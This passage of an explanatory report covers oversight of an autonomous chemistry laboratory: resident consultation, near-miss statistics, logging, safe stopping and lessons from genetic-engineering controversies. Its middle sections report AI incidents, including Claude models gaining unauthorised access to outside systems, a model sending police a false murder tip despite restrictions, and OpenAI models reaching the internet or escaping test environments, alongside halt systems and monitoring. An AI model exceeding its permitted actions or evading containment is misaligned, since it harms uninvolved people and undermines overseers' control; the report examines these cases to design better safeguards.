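A laboratory can lose more runs by skipping consultation than by holding it. Suppose angry residents later force the university to suspend night running for six months, much as late opposition has halted some geoengineering experiments. The laboratory would lose about 12,500 runs. If consulting would mean losing 4,800 runs, skipping it loses more on average only when the chance of such a suspension is above about 38%. If the university consults during construction, skipping it saves only money and staff time. An early consultation can also reduce building costs, because moving the fan's outlet on a drawing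 is far cheaper than moving it on a finished roof.

Evidence from real projects is mixed but includes some successes. Oldervoll and colleagues credit public engagement with more open and more widely supported decisions on nanotechnology and on water infrastructure in Milan. In a Nesta survey, 46% of respondents thought public support should matter more than finances in judging AI tools, while 18% put finances first. People don't always act on what they say in surveys, and Nesta promotes its own consultation method. Still, a university that skipped consultation to save money would probably struggle to defend that choice.

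### Signs of consultation for show

Critics call consultation "participation-washing" when it makes a decision look legitimate but participants had no real influence on it. Outsiders can often find signs of it in ordinary documents.

The clearest sign of a token consultation is that no decision was open. Haringey presented its cuts as unavoidable, and a laboratory might ask about running experiments overnight after signing a contract that depends on it. Comparing the date of the contract with the date of the first meeting would reveal this. Late timing is a more ambiguous sign. The Magic Notes sessions came after the pilots had begun, but Nesta published the participants' complaint and advised councils to consult before deployment.

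Hand-picked participants are another warning sign. If the head of the laboratory chose all six residents, their approval would mean little, so the chair should publish how the lottery worked, how many people declined and who replaced them. It is also suspicious if the university thanks participants for their input but records no changes and no reasons for making none.

But a consultation can properly leave the plan unchanged. The original plan may have been good, participants may want opposite things, or residents may have asked for something that would make the laboratory more dangerous, such as switching off the fan at night. The university still has to show that it could have changed the plan, and the best way is to state beforehand what would lead it to do so. For example, it could promise to move the fan's outlet if tests show that the noise would wake people.

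A long run of unchanged plans is harder to excuse. If three in ten consultations would normally turn up a good reason for a change, the chance of ten in a row without one is 0.7^10, or less than 3%. An outside reviewer who saw ten unchanged plans in a row should suspect that the university wasn't listening.

### A sample decision record

These entries show one concern that the university accepted, one that it accepted in part and one that it rejected for now.

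| Concern and who raised it | Decision | Reason | Who checks it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prop the fire door open on hot evenings (a cleaner) | Accepted. The arm will not start a night run unless a sensor shows that the door is shut | Smoke could spread through an open door, and the sensor is cheap | The building manager tests the sensor before the gate for unattended running, then monthly |
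| The extraction fan will keep people awake (two residents) | Accepted in part. The outlet moves to the far side of the roof, but the fan still runs all night | The builders have not installed the duct yet. Without the fan, vapour could build up | The independent engineer measures the noise in two flats during the first month and reports to the board |
| 500 ml of solvent is too much to leave on the bench overnight; 50 ml would be safer (a firefighter) | Rejected for now. The limit stays at 500 ml | A 50 ml stock would last the night only if each run were a tenth of its present size, and the chemists have not shown that they can measure such small samples accurately | The head of the laboratory reports the results of small-sample tests at the gate for unattended running, and the board reconsiders the limit before the residents vote |

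## Monitoring, reassessing and stopping

Reassessment triggers cover changes in the laboratory that happen between the dates the decision record sets for checking each promise. For example, the university may replace the planner in March when the next stage gate is in June, or the arm may drop three vials in one night.

### What each trigger requires

| Trigger | What the laboratory redoes | Who must be told |
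|---|---|---|
| New planner or model version | The forbidden-request tests, every estimate that depends on the planner's choices, and a spell of daytime running | The independent panel, before the change |
| New class of material, such as an oxidiser | The hazard list, the operating envelope, the fire calculation and the waste route | The panel, advisory board, fire crew and waste contractor, before the material arrives |
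| Higher throughput | Daily totals of solvent, vapour and waste, and the alarm thresholds | The panel, and the board if noise or storage will increase |
| New network access | The misuse entries, the list of people the planner could reach, and a test of cutting the connection | The panel, the board and the university's security staff, before the connection opens |
| Near miss | The search for a cause, and a check for the same fault elsewhere in the room | The safety officer the same day, and the panel in a monthly count |
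| Complaint | A measurement of whatever the person noticed, and the matching hazard entry | The board's chair, and the person who complained, within a week |
| New finding elsewhere | Every entry that relied on the old belief | The panel, and anyone whose agreement depended on the old facts |

The laboratory can finish a reassessment before it changes its planner, materials, throughput or network access, because it decides when to make those changes. Near misses, complaints and outside findings arrive without warning, so it can reassess only afterwards. A one-page note is enough for most near misses, since staff will soon stop reporting them if every report leads to a full review.

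To avoid unrequested changes to an outside language model, the laboratory should ask the provider for a fixed version and record that version with every run. It can also send the planner the same set of forbidden requests each morning and check whether its refusals change. If the provider withdraws the old version, the laboratory can't keep using it during the review, so the laboratory needs a simple statistical optimiser in reserve.

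Complaints can reveal problems that the sensors miss. A resident who smells solvent on the stairs may have found a leak whose vapour doesn't reach the sensor. The university should put a telephone number on the outside of the building so that passers-by know whom to call.

Somebody also has to look for relevant findings from outside the laboratory. A named member of staff could spend an hour a month reading accident reports, supplier recalls and corrections to published papers. If a manufacturer announced that a common cleaning fluid makes its vapour sensors less sensitive, the laboratory's estimate of fire risk would be wrong even though nothing in the laboratory had changed.

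### How many near misses are too many

Suppose the example laboratory normally has two near misses a month, or one in about 2,100 runs. If they follow a Poisson process, like the spills, the chance of exactly *k* in a month is:

P(k) = e^(−2) × 2^k / k!

The chances for zero to five add up to 98.34%, so six or more would occur by luck in only 1.7% of months. But the laboratory checks every month, so if six is the threshold for suspending night running, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.9834^12, or about 18%.

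Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real problems. The last column below shows how often the alarm would sound if a fault had doubled the rate to four a month.

| Near misses that set off the alarm | Chance in an ordinary month | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance in a month when the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 48% | 37% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 18% | 21% |
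| 7 or more | 0.5% | 5% | 11% |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

With a threshold of six, the laboratory would take between four and five months on average to notice that the rate had doubled, and with a threshold of seven it would take nine months. The threshold also has to change with throughput. If the laboratory made 100,000 runs a year with the same equipment, it should expect four near misses a month, and an alarm set at six would sound in about one month in five even if nothing were wrong.

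The calculation depends on the estimate of two a month being accurate. If the ordinary rate is three, the chance of a false alarm within a year rises to 65%. Near misses also come in clusters, because one worn gripper can drop several vials in a night, which makes false alarms more common than the formula predicts. An alarm set off by such a cluster is still useful, since somebody will replace the gripper.

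The safety officer should also investigate a very low count, because people may have stopped reporting. Any given two months in a row would pass without a near miss by chance only 1.8% of the time. Some events are serious enough to stop work after one occurrence. For example, night work should stop if vapour reaches the arm's motor while it is running.

### How clinical trials handle repeated looks

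Medical researchers met the same problem decades ago. If they test a useless drug once, using the conventional 5% threshold, they have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it has an effect. In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated how that chance grows when researchers repeat the test as data come in. It is about 14% with five equally spaced tests and about 19% with ten.

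Trials deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single analysis would need. Under a rule that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, a trial with five looks stops at the first only if chance alone would produce so large a difference at most about five times in a million. The threshold rises to about 4% by the last look, and the overall chance of a false positive stays at 5%. Gordon Lan and David DeMets later made the method more flexible by dividing the 5% among the looks as data accumulate, so a monitoring board can add or move a look and still keep the overall chance at 5%.

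The example laboratory should accept a yearly false-alarm chance higher than the roughly 5% that a threshold of seven would give, because a false alarm does much less harm there than in a trial. Stopping a trial by mistake can deprive future patients of a good treatment, whereas suspending night running for a week loses about 480 runs. With a threshold of six, a false alarm would cause such a suspension about once in five years. Trials often accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than for stopping because a drug works. A laboratory's monitoring also has no final scheduled analysis, so the average time between false alarms is a more useful figure than a fixed limit on the overall chance of one.

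Trials also give the job of watching the results to a separate data monitoring board, usually made up of doctors and at least one statistician with no stake in the outcome. The board sees the results for each treatment, which the researchers generally don't, and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. In 1989 the board of an American trial recommended stopping two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because more patients were dying on the drugs than on a placebo. Many doctors already prescribed them in the belief that they saved lives, and researchers who shared that belief could easily have explained the early deaths away.

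In the example laboratory, two members of the independent panel could do this job. They would take the monthly count directly from the log instead of waiting for a summary from the head of the laboratory, who has grant deadlines to meet. They would still not be fully independent, because they can count only what the staff and the software record.

### What the logs must hold

A log should let someone who wasn't there work out what happened and why. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes recording every observation, proposed action, safety decision, command and device reply, and linking each event to the one that caused it. Investigators can then tell whether the planner proposed something dangerous, the safety software blocked it, or a device failed to carry out a sound command, each of which needs a different repair.

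Differences between device clocks can make events appear in the wrong order. If the vapour sensor's clock runs ten seconds ahead of the fan's, the log may show the fan speeding up before the alarm that triggered it. The framework therefore records the differences between clocks and doesn't rely on the order in which messages arrive. It also marks missing or out-of-date readings, so that nobody later mistakes an old temperature for a current one. The team has not yet validated the full design on laboratory hardware.

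The example laboratory should also log the planner's version, the envelope in force, the network connections open during the run and the name of anyone who intervened. It should log refused requests too, because a planner that reaches its limits more and more often may be developing a problem. The laboratory should keep the log on a computer that the planner can't write to.

An investigation at the AI company Anthropic shows how a missing label can cause an incident to be overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It missed another batch of transcripts, which it found only in August while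 gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as severe. If every transcript had reliably recorded whether the model was connected, the first search could have been a simple lookup. Having an outside evaluator had also helped before the evaluator reviewed anything, because preparing the material exposed the gap.

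### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on less serious behaviour, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a false tip claiming that it might have information.

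The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that those instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions allows everything else, including whatever its writers forgot to forbid. An operating envelope instead lists what the planner may do.

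Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The example laboratory could make about 11,000 runs in that time. The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

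Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact". In this case, that was partly due to the spam marking, which was not Anthropic's safeguard. The people affected also saw the impact differently. The police pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families, who had never agreed to take part in a test. A complaint could not have been the trigger here, because nobody in Philadelphia knew there was anything to complain about.

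Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations (also reported by Southern, 2026, in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*) until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is modifying its training to make a model less likely to work around a restriction when it should stop. It also notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

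These steps address the cause, and the internet ban is easy to check from inside the company. They don't include a public deadline for telling outsiders next time. The example laboratory should promise to notify anyone affected within 24 hours of confirming an event, even if it can't yet explain what happened.

### Who may stop a campaign

Anyone in the room, including a cleaner or a firefighter, should be able to stop the example laboratory's equipment without asking permission. The person on call can stop it from home, and the software stops it automatically when a limit fails. The panel and the resident members can still suspend night running. Stopping for a night loses only 68 runs, so nobody should have to justify stopping in good faith.

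Restarting the equipment should be harder than stopping it. Someone other than the person whose work is waiting should restart it and record what caused the stop and what has changed since. After an alarm count of six or more, restarting should also require the panel's agreement.

OpenAI recently had to make similar rules of its own. On 18 November 2026 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, following a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. In the example laboratory, a pause of the same length would mean about 1,500 fewer runs.

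EconoTimes describes three stages in OpenAI's current procedure: research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models test the barriers. If a research model does reach the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. The company says it has held back models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

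OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the halt system, which tracks the jobs that run models across the company's research computers and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also stops the output if Control Room breaks down. This is a good rule for any safeguard, and a laboratory should likewise go to a safe state if its safety software crashes.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or program decides to stop. They don't include the time it takes to notice a problem or act on an alert. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that in an earlier case at OpenAI, an alert failed to bring about the expected stop. The example laboratory should therefore measure the whole time from when vapour appears until the room is safe.

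All of this is OpenAI's own account, and the company still judges its own reviews. Employees can propose an incident for public disclosure, but disagreements go to an internal group. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases an aspiration. Outsiders can also apply pressure, as California did in November when it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's AI agents had escaped their test environments in at least 80 incidents, and asked a court to order safeguards.

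### Reaching a safe state

An autonomous laboratory is harder to stop safely than a language model producing text, because stopping mid-run can leave equipment hot or a liquid half poured. The heater can stay on after the planner stops. Cutting all the power isn't safe either, since that would also stop the extraction fan. The team has to work out a safe way to stop at every step of a run.

| Step | What could go wrong if everything froze | A safer stop |
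|---|---|---|
| Dispensing | An open valve keeps dripping | Valves that spring shut without power |
| Carrying a vial | The gripper loses power and lets go | A gripper that stays closed without power |
| Warming a blend | The hot plate goes on giving off vapour | Heater off, fan on, vial left in place |
| Draining to waste | Liquid keeps siphoning | A valve that closes the tube |

The right way to stop also depends on the reason for stopping. If the planner has lost its connection, the arm can put its vial back in the rack first. After a vapour alarm, the arm must stop at once, even if it is holding a vial, because its motor could ignite the vapour.

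Stopping safely is harder in other laboratories. Some reactions give off heat, and if the stirring or cooling stops halfway, they can speed up until the vessel boils over or bursts. A safe stop for these reactions means adding no more reagent while the cooling continues, perhaps for hours. In a biology laboratory, freezers and air filters have to keep running even if the planner fails or is shut down.

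Some doubts can be handled without a full shutdown. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* describes a design in which low confidence or an out-of-date reading can restrict the system to taking measurements or make it ask a person for confirmation. The design also keeps monitoring during long waits, such as a cooling period, when the equipment seems idle. The example laboratory should rehearse each stop with water in the vials, interrupting every step in turn, and do so again whenever the equipment changes.

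### The person on call at night

Many faults need human attention, and at night the person responsible is probably asleep. The robots of the A-Lab in Berkeley work through the night and halt when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. A graduate student then gets an email and a message, and can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem, according to Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. This is reasonable for a jammed rack, but a camera won't show acetone vapour, and somebody who has just woken up may be slow to understand what it does show.

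Better controls can help people fix problems in an automated laboratory remotely. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) had volunteers steer a laboratory's robot arm from a distance with a 3D mouse, watching through a camera on the arm's wrist. The volunteers had to finish an interrupted transfer, replace a missing vial holder and pick up a fallen vial. They tended to work faster when separate keys controlled some of the arm's rotations than when a single knob controlled every movement.

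In a second study, the volunteers took more risks when the system showed them no suggested path. Wu and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. Few people took part, and in the second study the guided attempts always came after the unguided ones, so practice may explain part of the difference. Both studies compared ways of steering, so they don't show how well a sleepy person would do. One clear advantage of remote control is that nobody has to walk into a room that may be full of vapour.

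Automation weakens operators' ability to intervene in an emergency. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle the rare, serious failures. Operators who no longer do the routine work lose the skill and the feel for the process that they need when it fails. Mica Endsley added in 2023 that the more capable and adaptable an AI system becomes, the harder it is for people to understand it well enough to supervise it.

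Da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) say in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* that both arguments apply to self-driving laboratories. They are most concerned about young scientists, who may never learn how a faulty pipette feels. Their paper is an opinion piece and doesn't measure any loss of skill in such laboratories. Older experiments on attention support part of their case. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching a pointer for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour, and a student watching a robot arm all night has a much duller task.

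To address both problems, everyone on the example laboratory's call list could run the solvent screen by hand for one day a month, so that they know how a normal blend looks and pours. The safety officer could also set off a test alarm at night and time the response. But even if people answered all 12 monthly drills in a year, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. Answering every weekly drill for a year would lower that limit to about 6%, but the drills would disturb people's sleep on 52 nights. The university should therefore allow unattended running only if the room reaches a safe state when nobody answers the telephone.

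## What genetic engineering shows about public involvement

No autonomous laboratory appears to have tried the whole procedure yet, but biologists have argued with the public about risky experiments since the 1970s. Some of those arguments began after the researchers had already made all the important decisions, though one began before they had done any experiments.

### Asilomar, where experts wrote the rules

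In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume the work. They matched the containment to the estimated danger of each type of experiment and ruled out a few types altogether.

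NIH turned the agreement into guidelines, which it released on 23 June 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory restricted entry and kept its air pressure below that of the corridor, so that air leaked in rather than out.

Asilomar worked well as an early assessment. The scientists paused experiments before any known accident, and NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared harms did not appear. But most of the participants did this kind of research or wanted to. A few lawyers and journalists attended, but technicians and people who lived near laboratories took no part. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda to focus the meeting on safety.

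### The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, and its biologists disagreed about whether the laboratory would be safe. The city council held its first public hearing on the day NIH released its guidelines. At the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and decided to create a review board, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium, which lasted about seven months in all.

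The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones who had not taken a side. He picked residents instead, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a businessman and former mayor, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, and an infectious disease doctor.

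Sullivan asked them only whether P3 research could harm public health in the city. They could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and could hire consultants if he agreed. They had no power to decide anything. They spent roughly 100 hours over about four months hearing evidence and deliberating.

In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 work under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. Researchers would have to use specially weakened bacteria and check them for resistance to common antibiotics, and a new city committee would oversee the work. The National Library of Medicine notes that Cambridge also went beyond NIH by requiring safety training and giving laboratory technicians a place on the universities' committees.

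The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, still wanted to ban the research completely. After his amendment failed in February, he joined the other eight councillors in adopting the board's proposals (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The city banned only the work that needed the tightest containment (Science Museum Group, *Two volumes of transcripts from a hearing*).

Scientists on both sides respected the result. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, told The Harvard Crimson that the board "did a very important and highly successful job educating itself". Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed.

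The board's advice counted because the council had already stopped the work and was waiting for an answer. Harvard had also not yet built its laboratory, so the pause was less disruptive than it would have been a year later. Oversight continued after that, and *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that in December 1977 three former board members were advising the new city committee on how to monitor the research.

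It is harder to say whether the conditions made anyone safer, because recombinant DNA work caused no known outbreak either in Cambridge or in cities without such a board. Biotechnology companies later clustered in Cambridge, and some people credit its clear rules, but Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted many of those companies anyway.

### Outsiders on biosafety committees

The NIH guidelines made each institution set up a committee to check its own recombinant DNA work, and a 1978 revision added outside members. Today's institutional biosafety committees descend from these committees. According to the guidelines, as quoted on the University of Kansas Medical Center's *Committee Membership* page, the two unaffiliated members are supposed to "represent the interest of the surrounding community", but that wording doesn't require them to ask the community what its interest is or to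 report back to it.

The committees have a mixed record. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred of them for their minutes. It reported that some had never met and that others would not release their minutes or had blacked out most of the text. Three years later the group discovered through a public-records request that Texas A&M University had failed to report a worker's infection with *Brucella*, a bacterium that the government regulates as a possible weapon. The university's own oversight had not brought the infection to light. Federal officials then suspended the university's work on such agents.

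NIH began a review of biosafety oversight in September 2025 (NIH, 2025). It held six regional listening sessions and received more than 200 comments before publishing a draft policy in August 2026. It heard conflicting requests. NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026) records that one campaign group wanted public involvement to be a cornerstone of the policy. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, also saw gaps in oversight but said that reporting minimal-risk exposures to NIH was burdensome.

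The draft gives something to each:

| Subject | Current rules | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Committee minutes | Institutions post minutes of meetings held since June 2025 | The same, using a required template |
| Incident reports | The public can request those sent to NIH | Institutions post every report on their websites, including minor ones that NIH does not need to see |
| Lower-risk research | The committee cannot delegate its review | One member or a small group may approve certain kinds |

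Delegated review would save time, but the outside members might not see some of the work before it starts. The posted incident reports could matter more to neighbours, because anyone could read them without sitting on the committee.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also contains two provisions that would affect autonomous biology. A committee could approve research for at most three years, and would have to review any change that might affect the safety assessment before the change was made. If a laboratory designed a new disease-causing agent with no assigned containment level, the committee could not approve the work until NIH had set one, so a planner that kept designing such agents would have to stop and wait each time. The draft gives organisms made with the help of AI as an example of novel agents.

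The policy, still a draft in early December 2026, excludes deliberate releases outside the laboratory.

### Testing gene drives in phases

The release of a modified organism is harder to undo than a laboratory experiment, and gene drives make it much harder. Normally, a parent with one copy of a gene passes it to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, in some designs to nearly all, so the gene can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals that carry it.

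The arithmetic is simple for a perfect drive in a population that mates at random. Let *p* be the share of gene copies that do not carry the drive. An offspring escapes the drive only if it inherits a normal copy from both parents, which has probability *p*². After *n* generations, the share without the drive is:

p^(2^n)

If the drive starts in 1% of gene copies, *p* is 0.99. After seven generations the drive is in about 72% of copies, and after nine it is in more than 99%. Real drives work less well, because they can harm the animals that carry them and resistance can develop.

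In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended testing gene drives in phases. Researchers would prepare the work, then move from the laboratory to confined field trials, staged releases and long-term monitoring. At checkpoints called stage gates, they would have to meet set conditions before moving on. The committee found too little evidence to support releasing any gene drive, but thought the possible benefits justified laboratory research and tightly controlled field trials.

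It also recommended public engagement throughout, and distinguished between communities near a release site, stakeholders with a direct professional or personal interest, and wider publics. Each group might need a different form of involvement.

Phased testing is difficult with gene drives because a few animals that escape from a confined trial could spread the gene as widely as a planned release would. Some projects therefore begin with modified animals that have no gene drive, so that if any escape, the modified gene is likely to disappear from the wild population.

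### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, an international research project, followed this approach. Its team at a health research institute in Burkina Faso had worked there since 2012 and planned to release mosquitoes without a gene drive long before releasing any with one. In 2019, after receiving legal authorisation and the village's agreement, it released sterile males in the village of Bana. According to *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*, the team wanted to learn how long the males lived, how far they flew, whether they joined mating swarms and how many wild mosquitoes there were.

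The next release used male mosquitoes that father mostly sons. Only females bite, so having fewer of them could reduce malaria. By July 2025 the national biosafety agency, the environmental agency and a health research ethics committee had approved the project, and the villages at its field sites had agreed. On 11 August the team released males in the village of Souroukoudingan, 16,000 of them according to ISAAA's *Burkina Faso Suspends Field Trials of GM Mosquito* (2025).

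A week later the authorities told the team to stop, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended all the project's activities in the country. Target Malaria says its team had followed national law and worked with the authorities. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that the government sealed the facilities and ordered the remaining samples destroyed, and that a national coalition of critics had strongly opposed the release.

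Accounts of why Burkina Faso halted the gene drive project emphasise different reasons. *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) describes a disinformation campaign and reports that the government cited a lack of public support. National Daily's *Burkina Faso halts Bill Gates–backed genetically modified Mosquito program* mentions ethical, ecological and sovereignty concerns, and links the decision to the military government's hardening attitude towards foreign-backed organisations.

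The villagers had a say before the release, but only over whether to allow it on their own land. People elsewhere in the country also cared about the project, and some had more power than the villagers. The project might have lasted longer if it had persuaded more of its national critics. It might equally have ended anyway, since a military government can withdraw a permit whether or not the engagement was good.

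The work does not appear to have resumed in Burkina Faso, but it continues elsewhere. A study of modified mosquitoes is planned in Djibouti, according to LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*. In November 2026, SciDev.Net's explainer *Malaria control* reported that gene-drive research was getting closer to Africa and that who controls it was still an open question.

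### Two votes on Oxitec's mosquitoes

In November 2016, the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District asked voters about its plan to test genetically engineered mosquitoes in Key Haven, a small suburb near Key West. The British company Oxitec had developed the mosquitoes, which were male *Aedes aegypti* whose offspring die young. This species spreads dengue and Zika.

About 65% of voters in Key Haven opposed the trial, but about 58% across Monroe County, which covers the Keys, supported it. Neither vote was binding. The district's board decided to go ahead with a trial, but not in Key Haven.

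The trial took another four and a half years to begin. By then federal responsibility for it had moved to the Environmental Protection Agency, and Oxitec had replaced the mosquito with a new strain in which only the female offspring die. The agency approved a trial in 2020, the district's board agreed that August, and releases began in spring 2021 on other islands in the Keys. The agency later extended its permission, and releases continued.

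The ballot let Key Haven's residents keep the trial out of their neighbourhood. But people near the later sites had voted on a different mosquito, when the district planned to release it elsewhere, and it is easier to approve of a trial in another suburb. The district held no second ballot, and the elected board's approval was a weaker substitute for asking the people who now lived beside the release boxes.

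The two results also show how much the outcome depends on who votes. If the example university polled its whole city about running the laboratory at night, a few thousand people who live miles away could outvote the 200 residents. The wider city's views matter if it is paying for the laboratory, but they shouldn't override a refusal by the people who would breathe the smoke.

### Mice Against Ticks

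Scientists led by Kevin Esvelt of MIT asked residents much earlier. On the Massachusetts islands of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, many people catch Lyme disease from ticks, many of which pick up the infection from white-footed mice. Their Mice Against Ticks project aims to give the mice inherited resistance so that fewer ticks become infected.

Buchthal, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Mice Against Ticks*, describe how the scientists presented the idea in June and July 2016 to about 30 people on Nantucket, to the health agents of the six towns on Martha's Vineyard, and to about 100 people at a library there. They began the project's experiments only after these meetings. Residents heard several options for each part of the design:

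- **Resistance.** The mice could resist the Lyme bacterium, the ticks or both.
- **DNA.** The added DNA could come only from white-footed mice, or from other species as well, which would be quicker and might work better.
- **Release.** The team could release many mice, or use a form of gene drive designed to stay local, which would need far fewer. It refused to build a drive that could spread without limit.

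In a show of hands, a large majority of residents favoured protection against both Lyme disease and ticks. In later conversations, a smaller majority seemed to prefer using only native DNA. This ruled out the gene drive that the team had in mind, so the team changed its plan. Residents also pointed out possible ecological effects that the scientists had missed.

The project later gave residents a more lasting role. *Driving towards ecotechnologies* reports that each island's board of health appointed a steering committee that includes a vocal sceptic. The scientists plan to start with field trials on mostly uninhabited islands, comparing islands where they release resistant mice, an equal number of ordinary mice, or none. If something went wrong, they could in principle trap the resistant mice and replace them with ordinary ones.

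The early evidence of what people wanted is limited. The approximately 130 people at the two public meetings chose to attend, and nobody counted votes on the DNA question. Buchthal and colleagues admit that they also argued against one of the views they were trying to learn about. They thought people preferred native DNA partly out of a belief that genes don't move between distant species, so they told audiences that a quarter of the cow genome came from snakes.

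After ten years, the project has not yet released any engineered mice. In April, Buchthal, Chory and colleagues (2026) reported tests on laboratory mice in *Heritable immunization of mice against Lyme disease enables ecological disease prevention*. After infected ticks bit them, 80% of the engineered mice tested passed no infection to the next ticks that fed on them. The team has not yet put the antibody gene into white-footed mice, though it has been collecting data on possible trial islands for several years.

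The first design used a genetic switch from the mouse's own albumin gene and did not protect the animals reliably. The successful one uses a much stronger switch that combines viral, chicken and rabbit DNA. This is fine for a laboratory test, but it isn't what people at the 2016 meetings seemed to want in their wild mice. The scientists may find a native switch that works. If they can't, they should ask the islanders again, because nobody could yet measure the drawbacks of the choice when residents were first consulted.

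### What an autonomous laboratory can copy

The Cambridge board reviewed P3 work as a class and set conditions for all of it, but never reviewed individual experiments. An advisory board can review an operating envelope the same way, so ordinary residents can have a say in 50,000 runs a year without following any of them.

They will need enough time, though. The Cambridge members spent about 100 hours on one question, while three evening meetings at the example laboratory might total nine hours. With an independent engineer's help, that could be enough to decide on night running, but not to judge whether the planner's software is sound. The university should leave that judgment to the independent panel, or pay a few residents to study the software for several months.

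Like the islanders, the neighbours should see real alternatives before the university buys anything. They could compare a planner that looks only for blends that are hard to ignite with one that explores all ten solvents, or one arm working at night with two working by day. Once the university has chosen the planner and the arm, the neighbours can only accept, refuse or add conditions.

It should also be clear exactly what people have agreed to. In the example laboratory, the residents should vote on a specific planner version and on specific hours, solvents and quantities. If a change to any of these could increase the risk to the flats, the vote should lapse and the residents should decide again. Otherwise the university could, like the Florida district, end up relying on a vote about something else.

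Burkina Faso's experience suggests that people outside the building, such as the city council, the fire authority or a national newspaper, could end night running even if all six resident members supported it. The university should brief likely critics before the first unattended night, and should not let doctoral students' theses depend on permission that somebody else can withdraw within a week.

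### Harms that travel

Scientists who release genetically engineered mosquitoes know the strain and the village where the release starts, so they can work out roughly who might be exposed and consult them. An autonomous planner's choices change from day to day, and the people they might affect can change too, so a biosafety committee could approve only a range of permitted modifications in advance.

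Phased testing also gives less reassurance about a planner than about an engineered mosquito. The mosquito has much the same genes in the field as it had in the cage trial, but the planner keeps learning after it passes a test.

The products can travel much further than the machine's noise or smoke. No trial island exists for a DNA sequence, which anyone can copy once it is online. The right people to involve depend on what leaves the laboratory:

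| What leaves | Who could bear the harm | Who could take part | A check before it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, vapour or noise | People in the flats | The residents | Limits on hours and quantities |
| A report that a blend is hard to ignite | Workers in any factory that adopts it | Manufacturers and workers' representatives | Another laboratory repeats the test |
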